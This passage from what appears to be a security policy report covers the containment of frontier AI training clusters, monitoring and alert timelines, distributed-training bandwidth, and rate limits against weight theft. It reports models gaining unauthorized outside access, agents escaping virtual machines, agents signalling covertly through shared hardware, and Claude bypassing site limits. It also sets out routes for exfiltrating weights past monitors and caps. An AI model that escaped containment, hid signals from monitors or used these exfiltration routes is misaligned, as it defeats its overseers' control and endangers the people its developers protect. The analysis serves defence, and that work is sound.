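Both kinds of isolation described so far slow researchers down, and neither stops a model inside the boundary from attacking the other systems there. A third approach is to leave the cluster connected and focus on containing each workload (each job that runs on it). A contained workload can use only the files, tools and network addresses the company has approved for it, and software monitors what it does. Staff keep their remote access, and the sites stay linked. OpenAI's practice comes closest to this approach, and its current and former employees have made much of the argument for it.

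### What an air gap would cost researchers

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune magazine in October 2026 that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would essentially mean placing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026). He called this a huge overhead and said it was unclear whether the security benefits would justify it for a company that acted alone.

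In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of people asking why the company didn't just disconnect its models responded on X. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports the engineer's explanation that training needs access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train. The engineer still thought the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

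An environment is a practice setting for a model, with tasks, tools and a program that scores the results. A researcher who builds one runs it, reads what the model did, notices that the scoring program rewards the wrong thing, fixes it and runs it again. In a hypothetical case where each cycle takes 20 minutes, she can complete 24 in an eight-hour day, but only three if somebody must also spend two hours reviewing each change before it enters an isolated cluster. She could do other work while she waits, but delays at the boundary slow work most when it consists of many small corrections.

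Adler assumes in the remark about Iowa that the isolated area ends at the walls of the data center. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could stay in San Francisco, but a company with thousands of people editing environments would have to either vet them all and build secured rooms for them or keep many of them away from its best models. That is still a large burden, though a different one from relocation.

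An air gap could also become more disruptive as researchers rely more on AI assistants and online services. AI companies would be less affected than most organizations because they can install their own models inside the isolated network, but researchers there would still lose live web search and other companies' tools.

In 2024, OpenAI argued more broadly that weights need to be online, unlike valuable secrets that owners can keep offline, such as the root keys behind web certificates or the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency. It said that nearly all of the weights' usefulness to society comes from online use, and that researchers need them on research machines to develop new models. The first reason matters little for a model still in training, which has no customers yet, so researchers' need for access is the stronger one.

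Adler's doubt about acting alone is harder to answer. A company that slows its own research may lose ground to competitors, and a thief who can't rob one company can try another. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a state steals the weights of company $i$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets at least one model from $n$ companies is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

Suppose four companies have equally good models and each has a 30 percent chance of theft (again, these figures are invented). The state then has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one company isolates its training and lowers its own risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to 67 percent. If all four do so, it falls to 19 percent. A company that isolates alone therefore takes on the full burden of doing so but reduces the overall chance only slightly. The argument is weaker for a company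 well ahead of its rivals, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. The argument also supports a rule that binds every company at least as well as it supports leaving clusters connected.

Containing a company's own models doesn't depend on competitors in the same way. A company that stops its models from attacking outsiders prevents that harm even if its competitors do nothing.

### Training without the live internet

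OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened containment in 2026 after their models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during training or testing. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the first changes. OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for jobs that run model-written code. It arranged its controls so that a break-in at one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when nobody is using them.

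The company also expanded its monitoring, which works in stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a problem. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

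The larger change came on October 23, when OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for frontier training and the results of testing them. Models still learn to browse, search and use applications, but in an "offline world" of saved web pages, according to the company's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, may communicate only with other agents that the company has approved. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", as quoted by Campbell. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI can't yet cut every connection, because running and monitoring its tests still depends on a few.

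OpenAI also red-teamed the new setup by having teams of its strongest models attack it. Constantin reports that the models used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between jobs that should have had no contact. Some agents escaped the virtual machines that separate a job from the computer running it, and others signaled to each other through shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for hidden signals.

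In the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is narrower than saying they found no route, and it relies on the monitors to catch the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about, so it has reserved computing power to keep testing. It has also made red-teaming part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that such documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but admits that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

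OpenAI's October statement is about what models can reach. The company does not claim in it to have cut staff access, the links between its sites or its vendors' connections, and neither Campbell nor Constantin reports that it did. OpenAI used stronger language on November 18, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed "network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet" among the measures for containing models. Taken literally, this would also close some of a thief's routes. But a cluster can be off the internet and still have private lines to offices, other sites and a cloud provider's management systems. Microsoft, for example, describes its Atlanta Fairwater site, which OpenAI probably uses, as connected to the wider Azure cloud. The November wording therefore does not establish that OpenAI has air-gapped any of its clusters.

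The internet restriction Anthropic announced on October 9 applies to testing. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, a news agency's account of Anthropic's report, says the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the step as extending an existing cutoff to all internal evaluations. Neither account says that Anthropic also took its training offline, although the company is fixing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions.

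Anthropic tested its automatic detection and blocking tools against the cases it had found, and the tools blocked all of them, according to The Tribune. That is a useful check, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block behavior nobody has seen yet. Anthropic wants several layers of protection because it thinks training models to behave as intended may not be enough.

Containment also takes money, time and computing power. In August, OpenAI wrote that its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and in September it stopped its top training work for another 11 days. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers. If power use grows in proportion, a company with 100 megawatts of monitored inference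 would need about 20 megawatts more for the monitors.

These costs weaken the case for containment as the cheap alternative. But a company that built an air gap would have to pay many of them anyway, because a misbehaving model cut off from the internet could still tamper with other jobs, the program that scores it or its own monitors. This overlap is probably the best argument for working on containment first.

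### Thieves and misbehaving models

A foreign intelligence service can steal the weights without the model's help by recruiting an employee, taking over an administrator's account or planting a flaw in a component before the data center receives it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national AI project built from existing parts could end up with Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers. It also calls insiders a big problem, because the Chinese government uses family and financial ties as leverage over people, and says that security at frontier AI companies is far too weak to counter top-priority attacks by states. Giving the model saved web pages instead of the live web blocks none of these routes.

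The monitoring wouldn't help much either, since OpenAI designed it to watch models. Even if it detected a theft, OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in about 27 minutes, unless the company also limited outgoing data.

Supporters of connected clusters can point out that an air gap doesn't keep out insiders or tampered parts. A bribed technician already works on site, and a tampered chip comes in with the deliveries. But an air gap would make it much harder to get terabytes out by either route. The technician would have to carry a drive past the guards, and the chip would have no outside network to send data over.

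A better reply is that a company can protect the weights themselves. In 2024, OpenAI proposed accelerators with their own cryptographic keys, so that weights stay encrypted until an authorized chip loads them. Someone who copied the encrypted files could not use them without the keys. OpenAI also wanted controls to keep the cloud provider's engineers away from the weights, and it suggested researching a remote "kill switch" that could isolate a data center or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. It conceded that the encryption technology was still immature on accelerators and that the versions for ordinary processors had contained vulnerabilities. During training, whoever controls the software that writes the checkpoints might be able to save an unencrypted copy of the weights.

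Some measures against misbehaving models also hinder human intruders. Someone who breaks into a single job has to escape the same sandbox as a model would, and finds fewer standing privileges to abuse. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a post, reprinted by ETV Bharat, that tools built around the company's cyber models had made it far more secure than its staff could have unassisted. A connected cluster can also receive a fix soon after someone finds a flaw, while staff would have to carry the fix into an air-gapped one.

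This overlap is smallest on the routes a state would probably prefer. An administrator's account can give access to the machines underneath the sandboxes, so an intruder who has one may never need to break out of a sandbox. The red-teaming that OpenAI has described had agents try to escape from inside the sandboxes, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who starts with a stolen staff login or a tampered vendor update.

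## How much data must cross between sites during training

Of the three approaches, an isolated network encrypts the link between training sites, the Weight Enclave rule forbids it, and a connected cluster keeps it. The burden each approach imposes depends on how much data the link has to carry. For the same model, a company can reduce that amount from more than a terabit per second to a few gigabits per second by changing how it trains.

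### Synchronizing at every step

A cluster usually has two kinds of internal traffic. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes a frontend network, which carries training data, checkpoints, logs and management access, from a backend network, which carries the exchanges that training itself requires. When a run spans two sites, some of the backend traffic must cross the link between them.

In data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients, which are averaged in a step called an "all-reduce". *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) describes a hierarchical version in which the chips at each site first combine their gradients over the fast local network, so only a smaller exchange crosses the long link. The sum of the gradients from a hundred copies of the model is the same size as a single gradient, so each site sends about one number per weight,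 whether it has a thousand accelerators or a hundred thousand.

If $n$ sites pass their data around a ring, which is a common arrangement, each site sends this many bits per step:

$$D = \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,N\,b$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $b$ is the number of bits per gradient value. The factor of 2 comes from the two trips around the ring, one to add up the gradients and one to distribute the totals. The fraction equals 1 with two sites and 1.75 with eight, and it stays below 2 however many sites there are.

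If two sites train a model with one trillion weights and 16-bit gradients, each site sends 16 terabits, or 2 terabytes, per step. If a step takes ten seconds, the link has to carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) estimates that exchanging a trillion one-byte parameters every second requires on the order of ten terabits per second. The same calculation as above gives 8.

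The ten-second step is an assumption, and a large cluster might be much faster. Training a model in which every weight works on every token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If a step processes $B$ tokens and the two sites together perform $F$ useful operations per second, the step lasts $6NB/F$ seconds, and the bandwidth for two sites is

$$R = \frac{Nb}{6NB/F} = \frac{bF}{6B}$$

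Model size cancels out of the formula because a bigger model has more gradients to send but takes proportionally longer to compute them. The required bandwidth depends on how much computing power the company has and how many tokens it processes between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that a site such as Microsoft's in Atlanta could perform about $3 \times 10^{20}$ useful operations per second, and it gives a batch size of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. With those figures, the formula gives about 13 terabits per second.

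Microsoft's network could carry that easily if its stated capacity of 400 terabits per second is right and a reasonable share of it runs between the two sites. The requirement would be higher for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Each step takes less time, but nearly every weight still gets a gradient over a large batch. Microsoft could compensate by processing more tokens per step, but very large batches eventually make training less efficient.

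### Synchronizing less often

The other option is to let each site train alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMesh*, describe how it works:

1. All sites start with identical weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for $H$ steps, using an ordinary training algorithm (the "inner optimizer"), without contacting the others.
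3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is called a pseudo-gradient, and it summarizes everything the site has learned since the last exchange.
4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. A second algorithm, the "outer optimizer", applies the average to the starting weights. All sites take the result as their new starting point and return to step 2.

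With $M$ sites, starting weights $\theta$ and site $m$'s weights $\theta_m$ after $H$ steps, the average is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted $\Delta$ from $\theta$, the new weights would be the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which moves the weights further in directions that have stayed the same over several rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this greatly improved the model.

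A pseudo-gradient is as large as a gradient, but sites send it less often, which reduces traffic. They can reduce it further by rounding each number to fewer bits. In the trillion-weight example, if the sites synchronize every 100 steps and send 4 bits per number, each sends 4 terabits every 1,000 seconds, an average of 4 gigabits per second. This is 400 times less than before. Over a day it still adds up to about 43 terabytes in each direction, more than 20 times the size of the model, which matters for anyone trying to detect theft of the model.

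The link between sites must be faster than the average of 4 gigabits per second, because in basic DiLoCo all the data crosses at once while the accelerators wait. To keep the wait to 50 seconds in every 1,000 seconds of training, the link would need 80 gigabits per second. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments, synchronizes them at different times, and lets each site continue training while a fragment is in transit. This spreads the traffic out, so the link needs to be only slightly faster than the average.

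Slow links can still waste a lot of time. Shin and colleagues used DiLoCo to train a small model of 150 million parameters on four GPUs in one place. They limited the connections between the GPUs to the speeds they had measured between distant Microsoft cloud regions, 580 to 940 megabits per second. The GPUs synchronized only every 50 steps but spent 65.8 percent of their time doing so. Communication took a smaller share of the time for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 7, or about 16 percent of the time.

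Training copies of the model separately also affects its quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo work trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI's reading of a 2025 study, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. By that measure, eight equal sites would have the effective computing power of a little more than five.

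### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, April 2026) is the most detailed public study of this kind of training so far. It focuses mainly on hardware failure. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site had to wait for the slowest one at each exchange, so a fault at one site could stop the entire run.

In the new design, each "learner" is a cluster that trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. A central program called the "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors, collects one fragment of the weights at a time from the learners, merges their versions and sends the result back. The syncer needs a fragment from at least one learner and allows a short grace period for others to send theirs before it proceeds. Learners that have processed more data since the last exchange count for more in the merge.

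In most of the team's experiments, eight learners each held the model as 24 fragments and synchronized one fragment per step, so the whole model was synchronized every 24 steps. The team also changed the syncer to average the lengths and directions of pseudo-gradients separately, except in the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. Pseudo-gradients from different learners point in nearly unrelated directions, so their plain average is much shorter than any of them.

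The team compared the method with ordinary data parallelism on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and on mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters at a time. The results were close. At 9 billion parameters, the new method's model averaged 68.0 percent on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for the ordinary one, and scored about a point lower on images. With a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the new method scored 69.8 percent on text, against 70.1 for ordinary data parallelism.

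Differences on individual tests were larger and in both directions. After brief further training, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with the new method scored 2.8 points lower on a knowledge test and 11.6 points higher on a mathematics test. Gaps this large in opposite directions suggest that the benchmarks are too noisy to reveal a small loss in quality.

The team also estimated how much bandwidth the 5-billion-parameter model would need for the accelerators to spend 95 percent of their time computing:

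| Step time and number of data centers | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second, two data centers | 113 Gbit/s | 1.9 Gbit/s | 0.49 Gbit/s |
| 1 second, eight data centers | 198 Gbit/s | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s |
| 5 seconds, two data centers | 23 Gbit/s | 0.39 Gbit/s | 0.10 Gbit/s |
| 5 seconds, eight data centers | 40 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

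These numbers all come from a simulation. The figures for ordinary data parallelism agree with the formula above. Five billion 16-bit numbers make 80 gigabits, which take about 0.7 seconds to send at 113 gigabits per second. That fits into a one-second step if the accelerators begin sending gradients while they are still computing the rest. The figures for Decoupled DiLoCo are harder to reproduce. For two data centers, sending one twenty-fourth of 80 gigabits every second requires 3.3 gigabits per second, not the 1.9 reported, so the simulation may have used a longer interval between exchanges. Even at 3.3 gigabits per second, the method would need about 34 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

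The team's results on hardware failure also come from simulation. It modeled up to 2.4 million chips using only thousands of real ones, and reduced the amount of data per step whenever a simulated chip failed. The benchmark scores, however, come from models the team actually trained.

Google also tested the method over real distances, training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners spread across the US Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the links between these regions had 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. Training was about as fast as with all learners in one data center, because the exchange took less time than a single step and could run in the background. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived",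 since a company planning a large synchronous run would have arranged for more bandwidth. The more useful result is that the new method worked over such modest links.

In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error on unseen data by only 0.09 percent, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent. Shin and colleagues nevertheless report good results with 1 bit, which records only whether each number is positive or negative. They add an average size for each block of weights and use a different inner optimizer, which may explain the difference. Their approach would cut traffic by another factor of four, but so far the evidence comes from small models.

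A site that drops out for too long creates a burst of traffic when it returns. It has to copy the current weights and the inner optimizer's running averages from another site. Together these are about three times the size of the weights alone, or 48 terabits for a trillion-weight model at 16 bits. The Google team limits this recovery to one full cycle of exchanges. In the example with 100 ten-second steps per cycle, the copy would need 48 gigabits per second, or 12 times the average traffic. The operator has to provide that capacity even if the link rarely carries that much traffic.

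### Dividing the layers between sites

With pipeline parallelism, a company can place the first half of a model's layers at one site and the second half at the other. Gradients for the weights then stay at the site that holds those weights. The link carries activations, which are the output of the last layer at the first site, and later carries the gradients for those activations back. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, consider pipeline and data parallelism the only realistic choices for links between data centers. The other methods exchange data within every layer, which is too often or too much for a long link.

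For each token, the first site sends one list of numbers whose length is the width of the model. If a step processes $B$ tokens and the model has width $d$, the traffic in each direction is

$$D_{\text{pipeline}} = B\,d\,b$$

The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. Chen and colleagues find that for Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and a width of 16,384, the gradients are about 24 times as large as the activations. For DeepSeek V3, which has more parameters but is less than half as wide, the ratio is 182.

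Pipelines may save much less bandwidth than these ratios imply, because the ratios apparently count only one small batch for each copy of the model. A training step usually contains many such batches, and activations have to cross for every one, while gradients cross only once at the end. With Epoch AI's figure of 63 million tokens per step, DeepSeek V3 would go through about 120 rounds of small batches, and its activations would amount to about two thirds of its gradients. For a trillion-weight model as wide as Llama 3, the same 63 million tokens would produce 16.5 terabits of activations in each direction, slightly more than the 16 terabits of gradients. Pipelines do still spread the traffic more evenly over the step.

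A pipeline also can't postpone its exchanges as DiLoCo does, because the second site has nothing to work on until the activations arrive. In the usual schedule, each site alternates between sending new batches forward and processing returning corrections. If every crossing takes longer than planned, small gaps appear throughout the schedule, and the total idle time grows with the number of batches. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that reorders the work to fill these gaps. It reduced training time by up to 33.6 percent compared with traditional schedules that used the same amount of memory.

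Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested a similar idea with Llama 2 models of 13 and 72 billion parameters on 64 Huawei accelerators in three regions. The links had a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 kilometers. They started more batches in advance so that each site had work while it waited. This cut the share of idle time by up to 79 percent but shortened the average step by only about 9 percent. If both results come from the same setup, the accelerators were originally idle only about 12 percent of the time. The extra batches also take up accelerator memory, which limits how much delay the method can hide.

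According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis made activations up to 100 times smaller by restricting them at each layer, and trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way. In the trillion-weight example, a hundredfold reduction would cut 1.65 terabits per second to about 16 gigabits per second for a ten-second step. Nobody appears to have published such a result for a model anywhere near that size.

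### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces a different pattern of data transfer, because one site can do all the training while others only generate practice attempts. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses in production. Its "rollout" workers generate the attempts, and its "trainer" workers update the weights. Generating the attempts can take more than 90 percent of the time, so it makes sense to do this wherever chips are available.

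The traffic is very unequal. New weights usually go out every few minutes to tens of minutes and can take up several terabytes, while Ye and colleagues call the tasks and answers "lightweight". Suppose the trainer sends a trillion 16-bit weights to a second site every ten minutes. This averages about 27 gigabits per second. If the second site writes 100 million tokens in that time, at 4 bytes each, it sends back about 5 megabits per second, or 5,000 times less. (The number of tokens is an assumption, but the difference would remain large even if it were ten times higher.)

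The weights need to cross only once per update, even if the second site runs hundreds of copies of the model. In TensorHub, a worker can fetch the new weights from any other worker that already has them, preferably a nearby one. Ye and colleagues report that avoiding repeated transfers between data centers cut the time rollout GPUs spent waiting by up to a factor of 19.

Workers still can't use a half-updated model. On a link of 27 gigabits per second, each new version would take the full ten minutes to arrive, and sending it in 30 seconds would require more than 500 gigabits per second. The company can let the second site keep using an older version while the new one arrives. Epoch AI notes that this form of training often uses attempts from a model two to five updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way with contributions from more than 800 machines.

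### How distance slows the exchange

More bandwidth doesn't make a message arrive sooner. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the way adds a delay for loading and unloading the data, on top of the travel time in the fiber. Chen and colleagues put the typical time for a message at up to 10 microseconds between data centers on one campus and 10 to 200 microseconds between campuses up to 40 kilometers apart. They measured 30 to 100 milliseconds between distant regions of a public cloud.

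The delay between sites matters more when they have to wait for each other more often. A message takes more than 5 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, so a single round trip in a ten-second step takes up about 0.1 percent of the time. If a company split individual layers across the same link, four exchanges per layer in a 100-layer model would add more than two seconds of waiting to every small batch.

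Distance also makes lost data harder to replace. At 1.6 terabits per second, the sender transmits about 2 gigabytes before the first confirmation can return from 700 miles away, and it has to keep that data in case some of it must be resent. According to *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, networks tend to give traffic between data centers a lower priority than traffic within them, and any packets lost on the long link directly lengthen the training step.

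Bandwidth and delay can also interact. In tests for *Agora* (2026), a system that trains models over the internet, the share of failed exchanges rose as delays grew, then fell because longer delays had slowed training so much that there was less competing traffic on the network.

### From small models to frontier runs

The arithmetic for synchronous training applies at any scale because it depends only on the size of the gradient and the length of a step. The claims about DiLoCo are less certain because they also depend on how well the model learns, which only experiments can show. The Google team's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site could support a run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, 100,000 times as many. It also estimated that, as of December 2025, the largest training runs over the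 internet used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models.

There are some reasons to expect the method to hold up. The loss in quality seems to depend on the number of learners, and a company with two or three large campuses would need only one learner per campus, with ordinary training inside each. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* says that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, and its data offer some support for this. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart with 26 billion training tokens, but slightly better with 1.3 trillion.

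However, the team never tested the trillion-weight example from earlier in this section, which assumed 100 steps between exchanges. With the team's 24 steps, the same model would need about 17 gigabits per second at 4 bits, or 67 at 16 bits. A loss of one or two percent, too small to detect in these benchmarks, could also be expensive in a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the newsletter Data Center Richness, the method will supplement the huge clusters that train frontier models, not replace them.

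Frontier companies may have little reason to test DiLoCo at full scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but a company that can afford such sites can probably also afford enough fiber to synchronize at every step and avoid any loss in quality. Companies that want a narrow link for security have the strongest reason to run the test, but they would have to accept the risk of a slightly worse model.

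## Whether links between sites can be inspected or rate-limited

Two large sites that synchronize infrequently can train one model over a link of about 4 gigabits per second. That is very little for a training run, but a thief who controlled the link could copy a trillion-weight model over it in about half an hour. To make theft impractical, a rate limit has to be more than ten thousand times lower than 4 gigabits per second. A company linking its sites must either find a way to train within such a limit or protect the link in another way, such as checking what crosses it.

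### How a cap on outgoing data delays a thief

The time it takes to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One trillion weights at 8 bits each make 8 terabits, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a full copy would take a year if the connection were capped at about 254 kilobits per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of about 17 bits per token of text, so the capped connection could still carry roughly 15,000 tokens a second. That is plenty for researchers who read test results, but far too little for a popular online service.

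The cap has to hold even if the attacker controls every server behind it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal from an AI safety group, therefore suggests using a cable that is physically incapable of high speeds. Optical splitters would send copies of the signal to several independent counters, each connected only to a display that staff can read. Redwood Research estimated about a 25 percent chance that the idea would cheaply ensure that nobody could take the weights without breaching the building's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that upload limits would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. It also suggested training in a separate data center with stricter limits and physically moving the finished weights.

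A thief can get a model's weights through a rate-limited link sooner by compressing them first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of its original training data, to recover lost accuracy. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent. Companies rarely compress their own models this far because they need them to run well immediately, but a thief can do the retraining after the theft.

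At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would take about 52 days to send under the 254-kilobit-per-second cap. The operator would have to lower the cap to about 36 kilobits per second to make the transfer take a year again. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may shrink further, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight, which would cut the 52 days to under five. They base this on how closely compressed weights match the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they did not repair and test a compressed model of that size, so the figure is much less certain.

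### Why regular synchronization defeats the cap

At 254 kilobits per second, synchronizing the same trillion-weight model just once, at 4 bits per number, takes about half a year. A different cap wouldn't resolve the conflict. If the model has $N$ weights and the link carries $R$ bits per second, the time for a full copy compares with the time for one exchange as follows:

$$\frac{T_{\text{copy}}}{T_{\text{sync}}} = \frac{N\,b_w/R}{N\,b_s/R} = \frac{b_w}{b_s}$$

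Here $b_w$ is the number of bits per weight in the stolen copy and $b_s$ is the number of bits per value in the exchange. The model's size and the link's speed both cancel out. With 8-bit weights and 4-bit exchanges, a thief needs only the capacity used by two exchanges. Synchronizing once a day instead of every 1,000 seconds reduces the average traffic about 86 times, but a link sized for that average could still carry out a full copy in two days.

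This assumes that the thief can use the whole link. A thief who can take only 1 percent of the capacity without being noticed needs 200 exchanges, which would take more than a year if the sites synchronized every two days. So a slow link might still offer useful protection, but only if the operator can reliably limit a thief to a tiny share of the capacity. That requires good monitoring, which a hard cap is supposed to make less critical.

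Compressing the exchanges between sites is of limited help, because a thief can compress the stolen model too. A copy at 1.15 bits per weight fits in less than a third of one exchange at 4 bits per number. If the operator cut the exchange to 1 bit per number, a copy would still need only slightly more than one exchange. Compression is also easier for the thief, who compresses the model once and can repair it afterward. The operator has to compress every exchange, and the resulting errors go into the training run.

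Partial synchronization doesn't change the total either. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo sends one twenty-fourth of the weights at a time, but after 24 exchanges it has sent all of them. A company could permanently leave some weights out of the exchange, but each site's copy of those weights would then be trained only on that site's data.

The one exception is fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which engineers freeze a weight matrix and train two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. For a square matrix 16,384 numbers wide and thin matrices 16 numbers across, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 268 million, or 512 times fewer. If all the weights of a trillion-weight model were in matrices of that size, one 4-bit exchange would take about eight and a half hours at a cap of 254 kilobits per second. Two sites could therefore synchronize daily under that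 cap, and stealing an 8-bit copy of the model would still take a year. The sites would first need to receive the frozen weights by courier. Ordinary pretraining can't use this method because every weight changes.

In reinforcement learning, rate limits are useful at some sites but not others. If a site only generates practice attempts and returns 5 megabits per second, with a cap at that rate, sending out an 8-bit copy of the weights would take about two and a half weeks. But the training site sends out the full weights after every update, so its connection can't have a useful cap.

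### When both sites are inside the boundary

A rate limit makes the most sense on a connection to a place the company doesn't trust. A training link connects the company's own sites, and in a data-parallel run each site already has the complete weights. A thief gains nothing by copying them from a site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta unless he can also get them out of Atlanta. The company could therefore treat both sites as one protected area, put a low rate limit on every connection out of that area, and keep the link between the sites fast.

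This is a good answer to the arithmetic above, provided that everything on the link goes to the other site. A compromised router at one end might send a second copy of the traffic elsewhere, or connect the link to an outside network. Someone along the route might divert the fiber to their own equipment. In either case, data would leave at the link's full speed without passing through the capped exits.

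An eavesdropper who could decrypt the traffic could calculate the finished weights from one checkpoint and a recording of every later exchange, without adding anything to the traffic. If the recording covered the whole run, the checkpoint might be unnecessary, because a model's starting weights usually come from a random number generator, which can reproduce them from a short seed.

The choice of boundary determines how long staff have to find an intruder who has defeated the other protections. A rate-limited exit gives them weeks or months, while a fast link may give them only minutes.

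### Fixed destinations, formats and volumes

An operator can restrict training traffic much more tightly than customer traffic. The equipment at each end can discard anything not addressed to the other site's encryptor. The operator also knows the volume in advance. A trillion 4-bit numbers take up 500 gigabytes, and addresses and error correction add a predictable amount. Independent counters like those Redwood Research proposed could therefore raise an alarm over a small excess.

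If the link were only just fast enough for the exchange, a thief would also have to replace some of the gradients with stolen data. But a site recovering from a failure could need 48 gigabits per second, compared with an average of 4. If the operator always left this extra capacity available, a thief could use the idle 44 gigabits per second to send out an 8-bit copy in about three minutes. The operator could instead keep the extra capacity disconnected until two people approve its use, or send recovery data by courier and accept the delay.

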